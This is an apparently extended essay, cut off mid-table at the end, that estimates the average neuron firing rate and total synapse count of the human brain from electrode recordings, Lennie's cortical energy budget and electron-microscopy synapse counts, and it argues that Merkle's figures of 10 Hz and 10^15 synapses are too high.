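In an article that AI Impacts quotes, Shoham and colleagues reviewed studies of how many neurons are silent. They argued that at least 90% are, based on the distance at which an electrode can detect spikes. A rough version of the argument uses two human figures from Pelkonen and colleagues. A small electrode picks up spikes from at least 50 micrometres away, and the human cortex has about 44,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so about 23 neurons should be within range. Jourahmad and colleagues usually found between zero and three single neurons per wire. Not all of their wires were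 in the cortex, but a wire that picks up three of 23 neurons misses 87% of them.

Some of the missing neurons may fire often but have spikes too small to stand out from the noise, or too similar to a neighbour's for the software to separate. The electrode may also have damaged cells as it went in. The calculation therefore gives the share of neurons that an electrode fails to isolate, and the share that are silent could be much smaller.

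Kerr and colleagues, whom AI Impacts also quotes, provide better evidence that some cortical neurons are very quiet. They recorded rat cortex both electrically and optically, and found with both methods that single neurons fired less than 0.1 times per second without stimulation. The agreement matters because optical methods can show cells that are not firing.

Researchers also sometimes exclude slow neurons deliberately. *Auditory Beat Stimulation Modulates Memory-Related Single-Neuron Activity* started with 346 units from the human temporal lobe and excluded 166 of them, almost half, because they never averaged 2 Hz in any of the time windows examined. This was sensible, since slow units would have weakened the statistics, but the average firing rate of the remaining 180 would be a poor estimate for the temporal lobe.

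The effect of silent neurons on the mean is simple to calculate. If s is the share of neurons that are silent or nearly so, then

> mean rate = (1 − s) × rate of active neurons + s × rate of silent neurons

Suppose the active neurons average 10 Hz and the nearly silent ones 0.1 Hz. If 90% are nearly silent, the mean is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.1 Hz. An electrode that detected only the active neurons would give 10 Hz, which is accurate for those neurons but higher than the overall mean. AI Impacts uses this reasoning to suggest that many estimates should come down by a factor of about ten.

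The result depends heavily on s. The mean is 5 Hz if half of the neurons are nearly silent, and 8.5 Hz with Levenstein and Okun's 15%. A recorded average of 10 Hz could therefore correspond to a true mean almost anywhere between Merkle's figure and a tenth of it.

The evidence does not show that 90% of neurons across the whole brain are silent. Shoham and colleagues wrote that the silent share may vary widely among brain regions and experimental preparations. In *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) cite Shoham and colleagues and a review by Barth and Poulet, but say more cautiously that up to 90% of some types of neuron in some areas may be effectively silent, for instance firing less than once every 10 seconds. Levenstein and Okun's cut-off was ten times stricter, so the two shares are not directly comparable.

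Recordings from mouse visual cortex offer some evidence against the idea that a large share of neurons are silent. *Long-Range Feedback Spiking Network Captures Dynamic and Static Representations* (2023) used Neuropixels recordings of 8,301 neurons in six visual areas, made while mice watched two films. It excluded neurons that fired less than 0.5 times per second, which were 7% of the total for one film and 9% for the other. If 90% of the neurons in these areas were nearly silent, one might expect more of them to fall just below the cut-off. This is weak evidence, though, because the neurons had already gone through spike sorting. A neuron that fires once every 100 seconds produces about five spikes in eight minutes, the length of the human speech experiment, and that is hardly enough for software to identify a neuron reliably.

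How much to reduce a published firing rate depends on the type of cell and on how the experimenters found it. A tenfold correction would make no sense for Purkinje cells. They fire without any input, so there is no reason to think that each recorded cell has nine silent neighbours of the same type. The correction would also be wrong for the whole-cell recordings of granule cells, because the 0.12 Hz average already includes the 62% that did not fire.

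### A rough mean for the whole brain

Calculating a mean firing rate for the whole brain requires the number of neurons in each large group and their average rate. Marblestone and colleagues give a total of roughly 80 billion neurons and say that half are granule cells. That share is probably too low for humans, because the 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues, which they cite for the total, put about four-fifths of human neurons in the cerebellum, where most neurons are granule cells. AI Impacts quotes an estimate of about 20 billion neurons for the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain. The table below rounds these figures to a total of 80 billion.

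| Group | Neurons | Low rate (Hz) | Middle rate (Hz) | High rate (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | 20 billion | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cerebellar granule cells | 59 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| All other neurons | 1 billion | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Whole brain | 80 billion | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The rates are judgements based on the recordings. For the neocortex, the low value of 0.1 Hz is the bottom of the typical human range. The high value of 4 Hz is close to the top of the 2016 temporal-cortex estimate, with no reduction for missed neurons. The middle value of 1 Hz is a little above the 0.7 Hz from sleeping patients, but well below the averages from depth electrodes to allow for neurons they missed.

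For granule cells, the low rate is the one Powell and colleagues measured at rest, and the middle rate is the spontaneous rate that Marblestone and colleagues cite. A granule cell would average 2 Hz if it fired at the rate seen in walking mice for a little over a third of the time. None of these figures are based on human recordings of granule cells, which is a serious weakness because these cells make up almost three-quarters of the neurons in the table.

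The rates for all other neurons are the least certain, because they range from 2 or 3 Hz in the hippocampus to 85 Hz in the deep cerebellar nuclei. This group also includes the Purkinje cells, which fire very fast, but people have only tens of millions of them. Thirty million of them firing 93 times per second would add less than 0.04 Hz to the whole-brain mean.

So the mean is probably a little under 1 Hz, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 3 Hz. This mean counts every neuron equally. Merkle's multiplication requires weighting neurons by their output synapses, which could raise or lower it. A mean of 10 Hz would require much more than one mistaken entry in the table. If every neuron in the neocortex fired at 18 Hz, like the macaque cells during the video, and the other groups stayed at their middle rates, the whole-brain mean would be 5 Hz. If every granule cell also fired at the walking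 rate of 5.3 Hz all the time, the mean would be 8.5 Hz.

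## What the brain's energy supply allows

The recordings put the average firing rate near 1 Hz, but that figure depends on guesses about the neurons that electrodes missed. The brain's energy supply provides a separate check because it limits the total number of spikes, whichever neurons produce them. Every spike lets sodium into the cell, and the cell uses energy to pump it out again.

Physiologists count this energy in molecules of ATP, which cells make from glucose and break down to power their work. The largest consumer is the sodium-potassium pump, a protein in the cell membrane that uses one ATP to move three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in.

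### From glucose to 0.16 spikes per second

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked out the limit for the human neocortex.

1. Brain scans show that cortex at rest uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose molecule, and with 475 grams of cortex, that makes 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute.
2. Drugs that block the pump reduce energy use by about half, so pumping gets 1.7 × 10²¹.
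3. Some sodium leaks in even when no neuron fires. Pumping it out to maintain resting voltages takes 1.3 × 10²¹, summed over 19 billion neurons and about as many glia, the brain's supporting cells.
4. After rounding, that leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP per minute for spikes.
5. One spike requires 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP of pumping.

The rest is division:

> 3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

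On this account, the average cortical neuron fires once every six seconds, 60 times more slowly than Merkle's 10 per second.

The energy per spike in step 5 is the most elaborate of these inputs. Lennie started from an energy budget for rat neurons and scaled it up to a human neuron with 17,500 synapses, 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex and 10 millimetres of dendrites. He assumed that half of the spikes reaching a synapse release no transmitter. Currents in the receiving cells then account for 52% of the energy, the axon for 33%, releasing and recycling transmitter for 9%, and the dendrites for 6%.

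All of this adds up to 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP, not 2.2 × 10⁹. Lennie probably left out the 9% for transmitter on purpose, because the sodium-potassium pump doesn't use that energy and the final step of the calculation divides only the pump's share. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) instead calls the mismatch a small error.

### The cost of 10 Hz

At 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP per spike, one spike per second from every cortical neuron would use about 80% of the cortex's normal energy. Everything other than spikes already uses about 87%. So

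> cortical energy use ÷ normal use = 0.87 + 0.80 × average firing rate in Hz

Lennie estimates that the cortex normally uses 44% of the brain's energy and that a young adult's brain uses 20% of the body's energy. With those shares, the formula gives the following results.

| Average rate in cortex | Cortical energy, relative to normal | Relative to the whole brain's normal use | Relative to the whole body's normal use |
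|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 Hz | 1.0 | 0.44 | 9% |
| 1 Hz | 1.7 | 0.73 | 15% |
| 1.8 Hz | 2.3 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 10 Hz | 8.9 | 3.9 | 78% |
| 13 Hz | 11 | 5.0 | 99% |

The rows for 1.8 and 13 Hz match Lennie's thresholds for using up the whole brain's energy and the whole body's. At Merkle's rate, the cortex alone would need nine times its normal energy, which is almost four times what the entire brain uses.

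A brain busy with a task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one, according to an analysis by Jamadar's laboratory described in Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). If all of that extra energy powered additional spikes in the cortex, the average firing rate would rise by about 0.14 Hz.

Energy use varies more in single regions than in the brain as a whole. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness or closed eyes to viewing a flickering pattern. Lennie calculates that this increase would support a firing rate of 0.8 Hz if the neurons were silent beforehand, or 5 Hz if they were already firing at 3 Hz. He considers the lower figure more likely because electrode recordings are biased towards active cells.

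Individual neurons can still fire fast. Lennie counts ten spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal, and the normal energy supply can support that in one out of 312 cortical neurons at a time if all the others are silent. The high rates in monkey recordings are therefore compatible with this energy limit. Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell (2008), in *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*, use baseline rates of about 15 Hz in an area that handles touch and 25 Hz in one that handles sound. If every neuron in the human cortex fired 15 times per second, the cortex would need 13 times its normal energy. Monkey cortex uses only about 1.5 times as much glucose per gram as human cortex, which is far too little to make up the difference.

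### A small remainder between two large numbers

The weak point of the 0.16 Hz figure is that it depends on a subtraction. Maintaining resting voltages uses about three-quarters of the pump's energy, and the estimate assigns the rest to spikes, so a modest error in either large number causes a big error in the remainder. Lennie tested many of his assumptions.

| Changed assumption | Sustainable rate |
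|---|---|
| Pump uses 40% of energy instead of 50% | 0.02 Hz |
| Pump uses 60% | 0.30 Hz |
| Cortex uses 0.60 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute | 0.51 Hz |
| 20% of spike arrivals fail to release transmitter | 0.12 Hz |
| 80% fail | 0.24 Hz |
| Half as many neurons per cubic millimetre | 0.23 Hz |
| Myelin, an insulating sheath, covers all axons | 0.18 Hz |
| Axons and dendrites 25% thicker, filling the same volume | 0.26 Hz |
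| A set of favourable assumptions combined | 0.94 Hz |

Lennie's conclusion that no single uncertainty has a large effect is fair if the question is whether the rate could be 10 Hz, but less so for the 0.16 Hz estimate itself, whose second digit is meaningless and whose first is uncertain. Published values for the pump's share run from 40% to 60%, and the estimated rate changes fifteenfold across that range. At 38%, no energy would be left for spikes. Lennie also says that the figure for the energy used at rest is less certain than the others, but doesn't give a range for it. If that figure were 30% higher, the firing rate would be zero, which is absurd, and if it were 10% lower, the rate would be 0.21 Hz.

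A much more reliable limit comes from assuming that the cortex uses all its energy for spikes, with none subtracted for resting voltages or making proteins. At 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP per spike, it could then sustain 1.25 Hz. AI Impacts also notes that even this extreme assumption raises Lennie's estimate only by a factor of 8. To reach 10 Hz, either a spike must use less than an eighth of the energy Lennie estimated, or the cortex must receive far more energy than the scans show.

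### How much a spike costs

Estimates of the energy a spike uses have fallen since 2003. Lennie's source was *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001), which was based on rodents. Attwell and Laughlin started with the minimum sodium that must enter a neuron to produce a spike and multiplied it by four, because sodium and potassium currents partly cancel when they flow at the same time. The factor of four came from the squid giant axon.

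Later measurements showed that mammalian neurons waste much less energy. In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) lowered the factor of 4 to 1.24 for cortical cells. This cuts the energy for the spike itself by 69% but leaves the energy for currents at the receiving synapses unchanged. Applying the same correction to Lennie's human neuron reduces the total energy per spike from 2.4 × 10⁹ to about 1.75 × 10⁹ ATP. The sustainable rate rises from 0.16 to 0.22 Hz, or to roughly 1.5 Hz with all his favourable assumptions. If all the energy went to spikes, the limit would rise from 1.25 to 1.7 Hz. A cortex firing at 10 Hz would need about seven times its normal energy instead of nine.

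Lennie's synapse count may also be too high. He uses 7 × 10⁸ synapses per cubic millimetre, whereas Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, lists 3.1 × 10⁸ for humans. With both the lower density and the lower estimate of energy per spike, Lennie's method gives a firing rate of about 0.4 Hz.

Recent reviews revise the energy estimates in different directions. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* accepts that older estimates overstated the energy used by spikes, but adds that they may have understated the energy used to recycle the sacs that hold transmitter. Doubling the energy Lennie allows for transmitter would lower the limit from 1.7 Hz back to 1.5 Hz. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* estimates that synapses use 80% of the brain's energy, far more than Lennie allows for all the effects of spikes. But if synapses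 used 80% of the cortex's supply, his estimate of the synaptic energy used per spike would still limit the average firing rate to about 1.6 Hz.

Scaling from rats to people adds another uncertainty, because human neurons may save energy in ways that rat neurons don't. Szegedi, Douida and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*, describe several such adaptations in one type of inhibitory cell. Between 60% and 80% of these cells have myelin on their axons in humans, compared with 25% to 40% in mice, and the human cells leak less current at rest. But this cell type makes up a minority of cortical neurons, and when Lennie tested the effect of myelin on every axon, the result hardly changed. Lower leakage would matter more if pyramidal cells shared it, because they would then use less energy at rest.

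### Why a rat's cortex could fire faster

Energy alone would not rule out a rate close to 10 Hz in a rat. Attwell and Laughlin assumed an average rate of 4 Hz and calculated a budget of 3.29 × 10⁹ ATP per neuron per second. BioNumbers' *Specific energy usage in neocortex* lists the result as 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, compared with actual use of 33 to 50 in rat cortex. Because the 4 Hz was an assumption, the agreement shows only that the energy supply can support such a rate.

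With Howarth and colleagues' lower estimate of the energy per spike, each additional 1 Hz uses about 4.1 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, and maintaining resting voltages uses about the same amount. They estimate that housekeeping, meaning upkeep unrelated to signalling, accounts for 25% to 50% of energy use. A rat's measured energy supply would then support firing rates between 3 and 8 Hz. Howarth and colleagues also cite recordings from the part of rodent cortex that handles whisker touch, where neurons averaged 7.8 Hz while the animal ran and 3.8 Hz while it slept.

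Human cortex gets about 12 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, roughly a third as much as a rat's. Human neurons are larger and sparser, but a gram of cortex has much the same structure in both species. Karbowski's table gives rats and humans almost the same number of synapses per cubic centimetre, and he finds that the thickness of axons and dendrites does not change systematically with brain size. One spike from every neuron in a gram of cortex should therefore use about as much energy in a person as in a rat. Combining the rat figures for energy use with the human supply gives a sustainable rate of 0.5 to 1.2 Hz.

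*Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* gives a formula of Karbowski's that leads to the same expectation. In the formula, glucose use per unit of cortex is the sum of a resting term, a term that grows with firing rate, and a term that depends on synaptic density and transmission. If synaptic density stays the same while energy use per gram falls in larger brains, their neurons have to fire less often, unless something else uses less energy.

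*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compares the brain's energy use per neuron instead of per gram. Across six species of rodents and primates, glucose use per neuron in the whole brain varied by only 40%. So a human neuron doesn't get extra energy to match its longer axon and dendrites.

The energy limit can also be calculated per synapse, which gives the kind of rate needed for Merkle's multiplication. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that primate cortex uses between 160,000 and 280,000 ATP per synapse per second, for all purposes. Lennie's figures imply that each spike arrival uses about 140,000 ATP, including the energy used by the axon. Each synapse could therefore receive at most 1.2 to 2 arrivals per second.

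### An estimate of 9.6 Hz

One energy estimate does match Merkle's figure. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) concludes that the human cortex has enough energy for an average firing rate of 9.6 Hz. It combines a low estimate of the energy per spike, 3.6 × 10⁸ ATP, with a high estimate of the power left for spikes after maintaining resting voltages, 3.66 watts.

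The spike uses less than a sixth as much energy as Lennie's, and about half as much as the original rat spike, which BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* gives as 7.1 × 10⁸ ATP. The paper attributes the difference to more precise measurements of the shape of pyramidal cells. That may be right, although it is surprising that a larger neuron with more synapses would use less energy per spike. But the lower energy use per spike does not by itself explain the 9.6 Hz rate. With only the energy that Lennie leaves for spikes, the rate would be about 0.9 Hz, or about 3 Hz if housekeeping took 25% of the total.

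The energy budget is the less plausible part of the calculation. Firing at 9.6 Hz would take 3.5 × 10⁹ ATP per neuron per second, more than the 3.0 × 10⁹ that Lennie estimates for everything the cortex does. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) gives a lower total of 1.9 × 10⁹, based on 3.09 watts of ATP for all the grey matter.

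Levy and Calvert (2021) examined the same energy supply in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, assigns 0.1 watts of ATP to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. The 2020 paper's estimate for spikes alone is higher than these two figures combined. Such comparisons are difficult partly because the familiar figure of 20 watts for the brain refers to the energy in glucose, and cells capture only some of that as ATP.

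If each spike uses as little energy as the lowest estimate in these budgets, neurons in the human cortex could fire at an average of up to a few hertz. An average of 10 Hz would require both that low energy use per spike and more energy than the cortex appears to have.

### From the cortex to the whole brain

Merkle's formula covers the whole brain, and AI Impacts tried to extend Lennie's estimate to match. The group assumed that a region's energy use is proportional to its volume times its average firing rate. It took the cortex to be 80% of the brain's volume and to use 44% of its energy, which gives

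> whole-brain rate = 0.8 × 0.16 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.29 Hz

Starting from 1 Hz in the cortex instead gave an upper figure of 1.82 Hz.

The 80% for the cortex's share of brain volume and the 44% for its share of the brain's energy use are based on different cortex sizes. Lennie obtained 44% by assuming a cortex of 475 cubic centimetres, about 37% of the brain by weight. The 80% comes from a study of a single brain that found a cortex of 1,006 cubic centimetres, which probably includes the white matter underneath. Using 37% for the volume reduces the whole-brain rate from 0.29 to 0.13 Hz and the upper figure to 0.84 Hz. Using the larger cortex for both shares also gives a whole-brain rate close to 0.14 Hz, because at Lennie's rate of glucose use per gram, a cortex that size would use about 94% of the brain's energy.

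The assumption behind the formula is a bigger problem than the mismatch. Lennie estimates that spikes use only about an eighth of the cortex's energy, so total energy is a poor guide to how often neurons fire. Energy use also varies by region, and Herculano-Houzel found that the average neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as the average neuron in the cerebellum.

Spikes use very little energy in the cerebellum's numerous granule cells. In Howarth and colleagues' energy budget for the rat cerebellum, granule cells use 71% of their signalling energy to maintain the resting voltage and only 10% for spikes. Raising every granule cell's firing rate by 1 Hz adds 0.7 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute to a total of 12.8. That increase works out to about 10⁷ ATP molecules per spike. A spike in Lennie's cortical neuron uses about 200 times as much.

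Howarth and colleagues assumed 3 Hz for granule cells because they lacked a good measurement. At 10 Hz, the total for signalling would be 17.7, still below the rat cerebellum's total energy use of 20.5, though little would be left for housekeeping. The energy supply therefore does not rule out 10 Hz in the brain's most common neurons. Evidence against it has to come from recordings, such as those of Powell and colleagues, who found a rate of 0.12 Hz in mice sitting quietly.

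The energy limit narrows the range for the cortex. The high whole-brain estimate from recordings, 2.9 Hz, used a rate of 4 Hz for the neocortex. Lennie's figures limit the neocortical rate to 1.7 Hz if each spike uses less energy than Lennie assumed. Using that limit instead of 4 Hz lowers the whole-brain estimate to about 2.3 Hz.

### Merkle's own energy bound

Merkle's calculation from energy contradicts his multiplication. He considered an axon whose myelin wrapping has a small gap about every millimetre. A spike jumps from gap to gap, and at each jump it discharges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. Merkle put the capacitance of one gap and one insulated stretch at 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts. The stored energy is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre.

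He rounded the brain's 25 watts down to 10 for useful computation. Dividing 10 watts by 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre gives at most 2 × 10¹⁵ millimetres of spike travel per second. To convert distance into synapses, he reasoned that a person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, enough time for at most 100 synapses in a row. The signal travels perhaps 100 millimetres in that time, so it crosses one synapse per millimetre. The brain could then do at most 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second.

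Spread over Merkle's 10¹⁵ synapses, the energy bound allows 2 impulses per synapse per second, not 10. He describes the bound as only slightly smaller than the 10¹⁶ operations per second found by multiplying the number of synapses by 10 impulses per second. But by his own figure for the energy per operation, 10¹⁶ operations per second would take 50 watts, twice what he says the whole brain uses.

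Both figures behind the bound are far off for the cortex. Merkle counted the synapses a signal crosses in sequence, but a spike also travels down every branch of an axon and reaches synapses along each one. Lennie's anatomical figures give 17,500 synapses on 100 millimetres of axon, or 175 per millimetre.

The energy per millimetre is too low by an even larger factor. Axons within the cortex are mostly thin and unmyelinated, and one that is 0.3 micrometres wide has about ten times Merkle's figure for capacitance per millimetre. Pumping ions also takes more energy than the membrane stores, and the receiving cells use energy too. The comparison below divides Lennie's figure for the total energy of a spike by the length of the axon. It uses both values for the energy of one ATP molecule implied by the 2020 and 2026 budgets, 6.4 and 9.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

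| | Merkle | Lennie's figures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per millimetre of axon | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 1.5 to 2.3 × 10⁻¹² J | about 310 to 470 |
| Synapses per millimetre | 1 | 175 | 175 |
| Energy per spike arrival | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 0.9 to 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | about 1.8 to 2.7 |

The two errors nearly cancel, so Merkle's energy per arrival is too low by a factor of only two or three, or by less than two with Howarth and colleagues' lower estimate of the energy per spike. This is a coincidence, because his argument about recognising images doesn't involve how axons branch. With the corrected energy per arrival, 10 watts would power about 10¹⁵ arrivals per second, half of his bound.

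Merkle's 10 watts is a separate error, and nothing offsets it. In Lennie's budget, cortical spikes and their effects use 0.5 to 0.7 watts of ATP. At an average rate of 0.16 Hz, these spikes produce about 5 × 10¹³ arrivals per second at synapses in the cortex. Merkle's figure is a reasonable upper bound, but the actual rate could be well under a tenth of it.

*Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) reports a similar calculation by Karlheinz Meier, with 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike and 10⁻¹⁴ joules per synaptic transmission. If each of 10¹¹ neurons fires once, the spikes use 10 joules and transmission across 10¹⁵ synapses uses another 10. A 20-watt brain could therefore sustain an average firing rate of 1 Hz. The figures are too round for the exact match to mean much, but at Merkle's rate of 10 Hz the same brain would need 200 watts.

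## How many synapses each spike reaches

A spike in the human neocortex reaches roughly 7,000 to 17,500 synapses, while a spike in a cerebellar granule cell probably reaches a few hundred at most. Merkle's figures imply 10,000 synapses per neuron across the whole brain. That is reasonable for the cortex but far too high for the cerebellum, which contains most of the neurons. His total of 10¹⁵ synapses is therefore probably two and a half to five times too high. This error is smaller than the one in his firing rate, but the two are connected because the energy a spike uses depends on how many synapses it reaches.

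### Counting a sample and scaling it up

Anatomists estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by counting those in tiny samples under an electron microscope, then multiplying the density by the volume of the tissue.

*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) describes both steps for the brains of five young men. To measure the volume of the cortex, the researchers laid a grid of points over slices of it and counted the points that fell on cortex. To measure density, they used the disector, a method that compares two thin parallel sections and counts only the synapses visible in one but not in the other. If Q is that number, a is the area examined and h is the distance between the sections, then

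> synapses per unit volume = Q ÷ (a × h)

*Estimation of the number of synapses in the cerebral cortex*, by DeFelipe, Marco and colleagues, compared the disector with a method that counts every synapse visible in every section and then corrects for the average size of a synapse. Without that correction, large synapses would be counted several times, because they extend through more sections than small ones.

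The five brains averaged 1.64 × 10¹⁴ neocortical synapses, with a standard deviation of 17%. About two-thirds of the variance came from sampling, mainly from the choice of tissue blocks, so the brains themselves differed by only about 10%.

*Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives a similar total of about 1.5 × 10¹⁴, but it summarises earlier counts, so it may not be independent evidence. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* quotes a third article, which gives 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, but took those figures from the 2003 article. The third article also gives a density of about a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre, which would make 4.75 × 10¹⁴ synapses in Lennie's 475 cubic centimetres of cortex, three times the total given in the same sentence.

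Decay after death seems to cause little error. In the 2001 study, researchers kept the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs for two days in the conditions normal for human corpses, and synaptic density fell by a statistically insignificant 3.9%. In *Volume electron microscopy reveals 3D synaptic nanoarchitecture in postmortem human prefrontal cortex* (2024), Glausier, Bouchet-Marquis and colleagues also found that synapses in post-mortem tissue closely resembled those in experimental tissue that had not decayed.

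The volume of the cortex is less certain. Lennie cites surface areas from 160,000 to 250,000 square millimetres, and much of that range is real variation between people. If the cortex is 2.5 millimetres thick, as he assumes, its volume is between 400 and 625 cubic centimetres, and the total number of synapses would vary in the same proportion.

### Counts since 2024

Newer microscopes image hundreds or thousands of consecutive sections, so researchers can follow each synapse in three dimensions. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, 2024) imaged 1.05 cubic millimetres of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Software found 149.9 million synapses, and the corrected total is 153 million. Manual checks showed that the software missed 11% of excitatory synapses and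 35% of inhibitory ones, and marked some that did not exist.

Cano-Astorga, Merchan-Perez and DeFelipe (2026), in *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain*, used many much smaller samples from the temporal cortex of eight epilepsy patients, typically about 450 cubic micrometres each, or roughly a trillionth of the neocortex. Experts identified each synapse, and software counted those inside a virtual box. To avoid counting a synapse twice in neighbouring boxes, the software included synapses that crossed three of the box's faces but not the other three. Five patients had 0.58 to 0.77 synapses per cubic micrometre. The other three, whose tissue contained abnormal deposits, had 0.33 to 0.41.

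*Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* used the same approach on the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, in three autopsied brains and found an average density of 0.41. These small samples come only from neuropil, the tangle of fibres between cell bodies and blood vessels, which made up 86% to 96% of the grey matter in the entorhinal cortex. The table below therefore reduces their densities by 10% and then scales every count to Lennie's cortical volume.

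| Source of density | Synapses per cubic millimetre | Implied total in neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Lennie | 7 × 10⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Karbowski | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 0.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cano-Astorga and colleagues, no deposits | 5.2–6.9 × 10⁸ | 2.5–3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cano-Astorga and colleagues, deposits | 3.0–3.7 × 10⁸ | 1.4–1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Entorhinal cortex | 3.7 × 10⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |

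The lowest total is probably too low. Shapson-Coe and colleagues' sample included some white matter, which has few synapses, and had only about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume avoids much of this problem. The sample had 9,500 synapses per neuron, and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the human neocortex at 12 to 16 billion neurons. That gives a total of 1.1 to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, close to the 2001 count.

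The highest recent totals come from a single layer of the cortex, and densities can differ between layers. *Three-dimensional distribution of cortical synapses* reports average densities from 0.47 to 1.22 synapses per cubic micrometre across layers of rat cortex. Results also vary within one layer of one person, as in one of the patients without deposits, whose six samples averaged 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.22.

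Most of these results fall between 1.5 × 10¹⁴ and 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses for the neocortex. The true number seems more likely to be in the lower half of that range, because the 2001 study sampled all of the neocortex and the higher densities come from narrower samples.

### The cerebellum and the rest of the brain

The cerebellum adds few synapses despite its many neurons. Granule cells send much of their output to Purkinje cells, each of which receives 100,000 to 200,000 synapses from them by the usual textbook estimate. Thirty million Purkinje cells would then receive 3 to 6 × 10¹² synapses. Granule cells also contact inhibitory neurons and each receive a few inputs themselves, so the cerebellum's total is probably around 10¹³.

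The cerebellum takes up about a tenth of the brain, or 130 cubic centimetres. If synapses were as dense there as in the 2001 neocortex count, it would have about 4.5 × 10¹³ of them. This is a rough upper limit, because the true density is probably lower. In *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020) found that synapses in mice were less dense in the cerebellum than in the cortex and hippocampus.

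Other regions, such as the hippocampus and thalamus, have much less grey matter than the neocortex and might add a few times 10¹³ synapses. The whole brain would then have 2 to 4 × 10¹⁴. That is within the range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ given in the 2013 edition of *Principles of Neural Science*, but Merkle's number is at the top of that range. AI Impacts prefers about 10¹⁴.

Merkle does not explain how he got 10¹⁵ synapses, but he may have applied a cortical average to the whole brain. AI Impacts suspects Wikipedia of a similar mistake, because Wikipedia multiplies the neocortical average of 7,000 synapses per neuron by all 10¹¹ neurons in the brain. The same Wikipedia passage gives 1 to 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses for an adult and 10¹⁵ for a three-year-old child, so Merkle's count might fit a young child better than an adult.

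The cerebellum's low synapse count also makes the average firing rate easier to estimate. Granule cells, whose firing rate in humans is poorly known, have a large effect on an average over neurons but a small one on an average over synapses. The neocortex has roughly three-quarters or more of the synapses, and most of those receive spikes from other neocortical neurons, so the synapse-weighted rate should be close to the neocortical firing rate.

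### Arrivals that pass nothing on

A spike that reaches a synapse does not always release any neurotransmitter. When it doesn't, the receiving cell's voltage stays as it was. Carlsmith quotes a textbook chapter that puts the average chance of release at a single release site anywhere from less than 10% to more than 90%, depending on the synapse. If a synapse has n sites and each releases with probability p, independently of the others, then

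> chance of failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each release site has a 20% chance of releasing transmitter when a spike arrives, a synapse with one site fails 80% of the time, and one with five sites fails 33% of the time. The brain can therefore make a connection more reliable by adding release sites.

Lennie calls his assumed failure rate of 50% conservative because experiments on rat neocortex near body temperature found failure rates below 20% when spikes were infrequent. But at least one of the studies he cites recorded from pairs of connected neurons, which often share several synapses, so individual synapses can fail often even when the whole connection rarely does. For example, if a connection of five synapses fails completely 20% of the time, each synapse fails about 72% of the time.

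Human synapses may be more reliable than those of rodents. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a review, describes synapses in layer 5 of the human temporal cortex that store more transmitter than those of other species. However, this evidence is anatomical and does not directly measure how often synapses fail to release transmitter.

Whether to count failed arrivals as operations depends on the purpose of the estimate. An estimate of how much signal passes between neurons should exclude them, because they don't change the receiving neuron's voltage. The table shows the difference this makes for the human cortex at three failure rates, using Lennie's firing rates.

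| Arrivals that fail | Sustainable rate | Arrivals per second | Successful transmissions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 Hz | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
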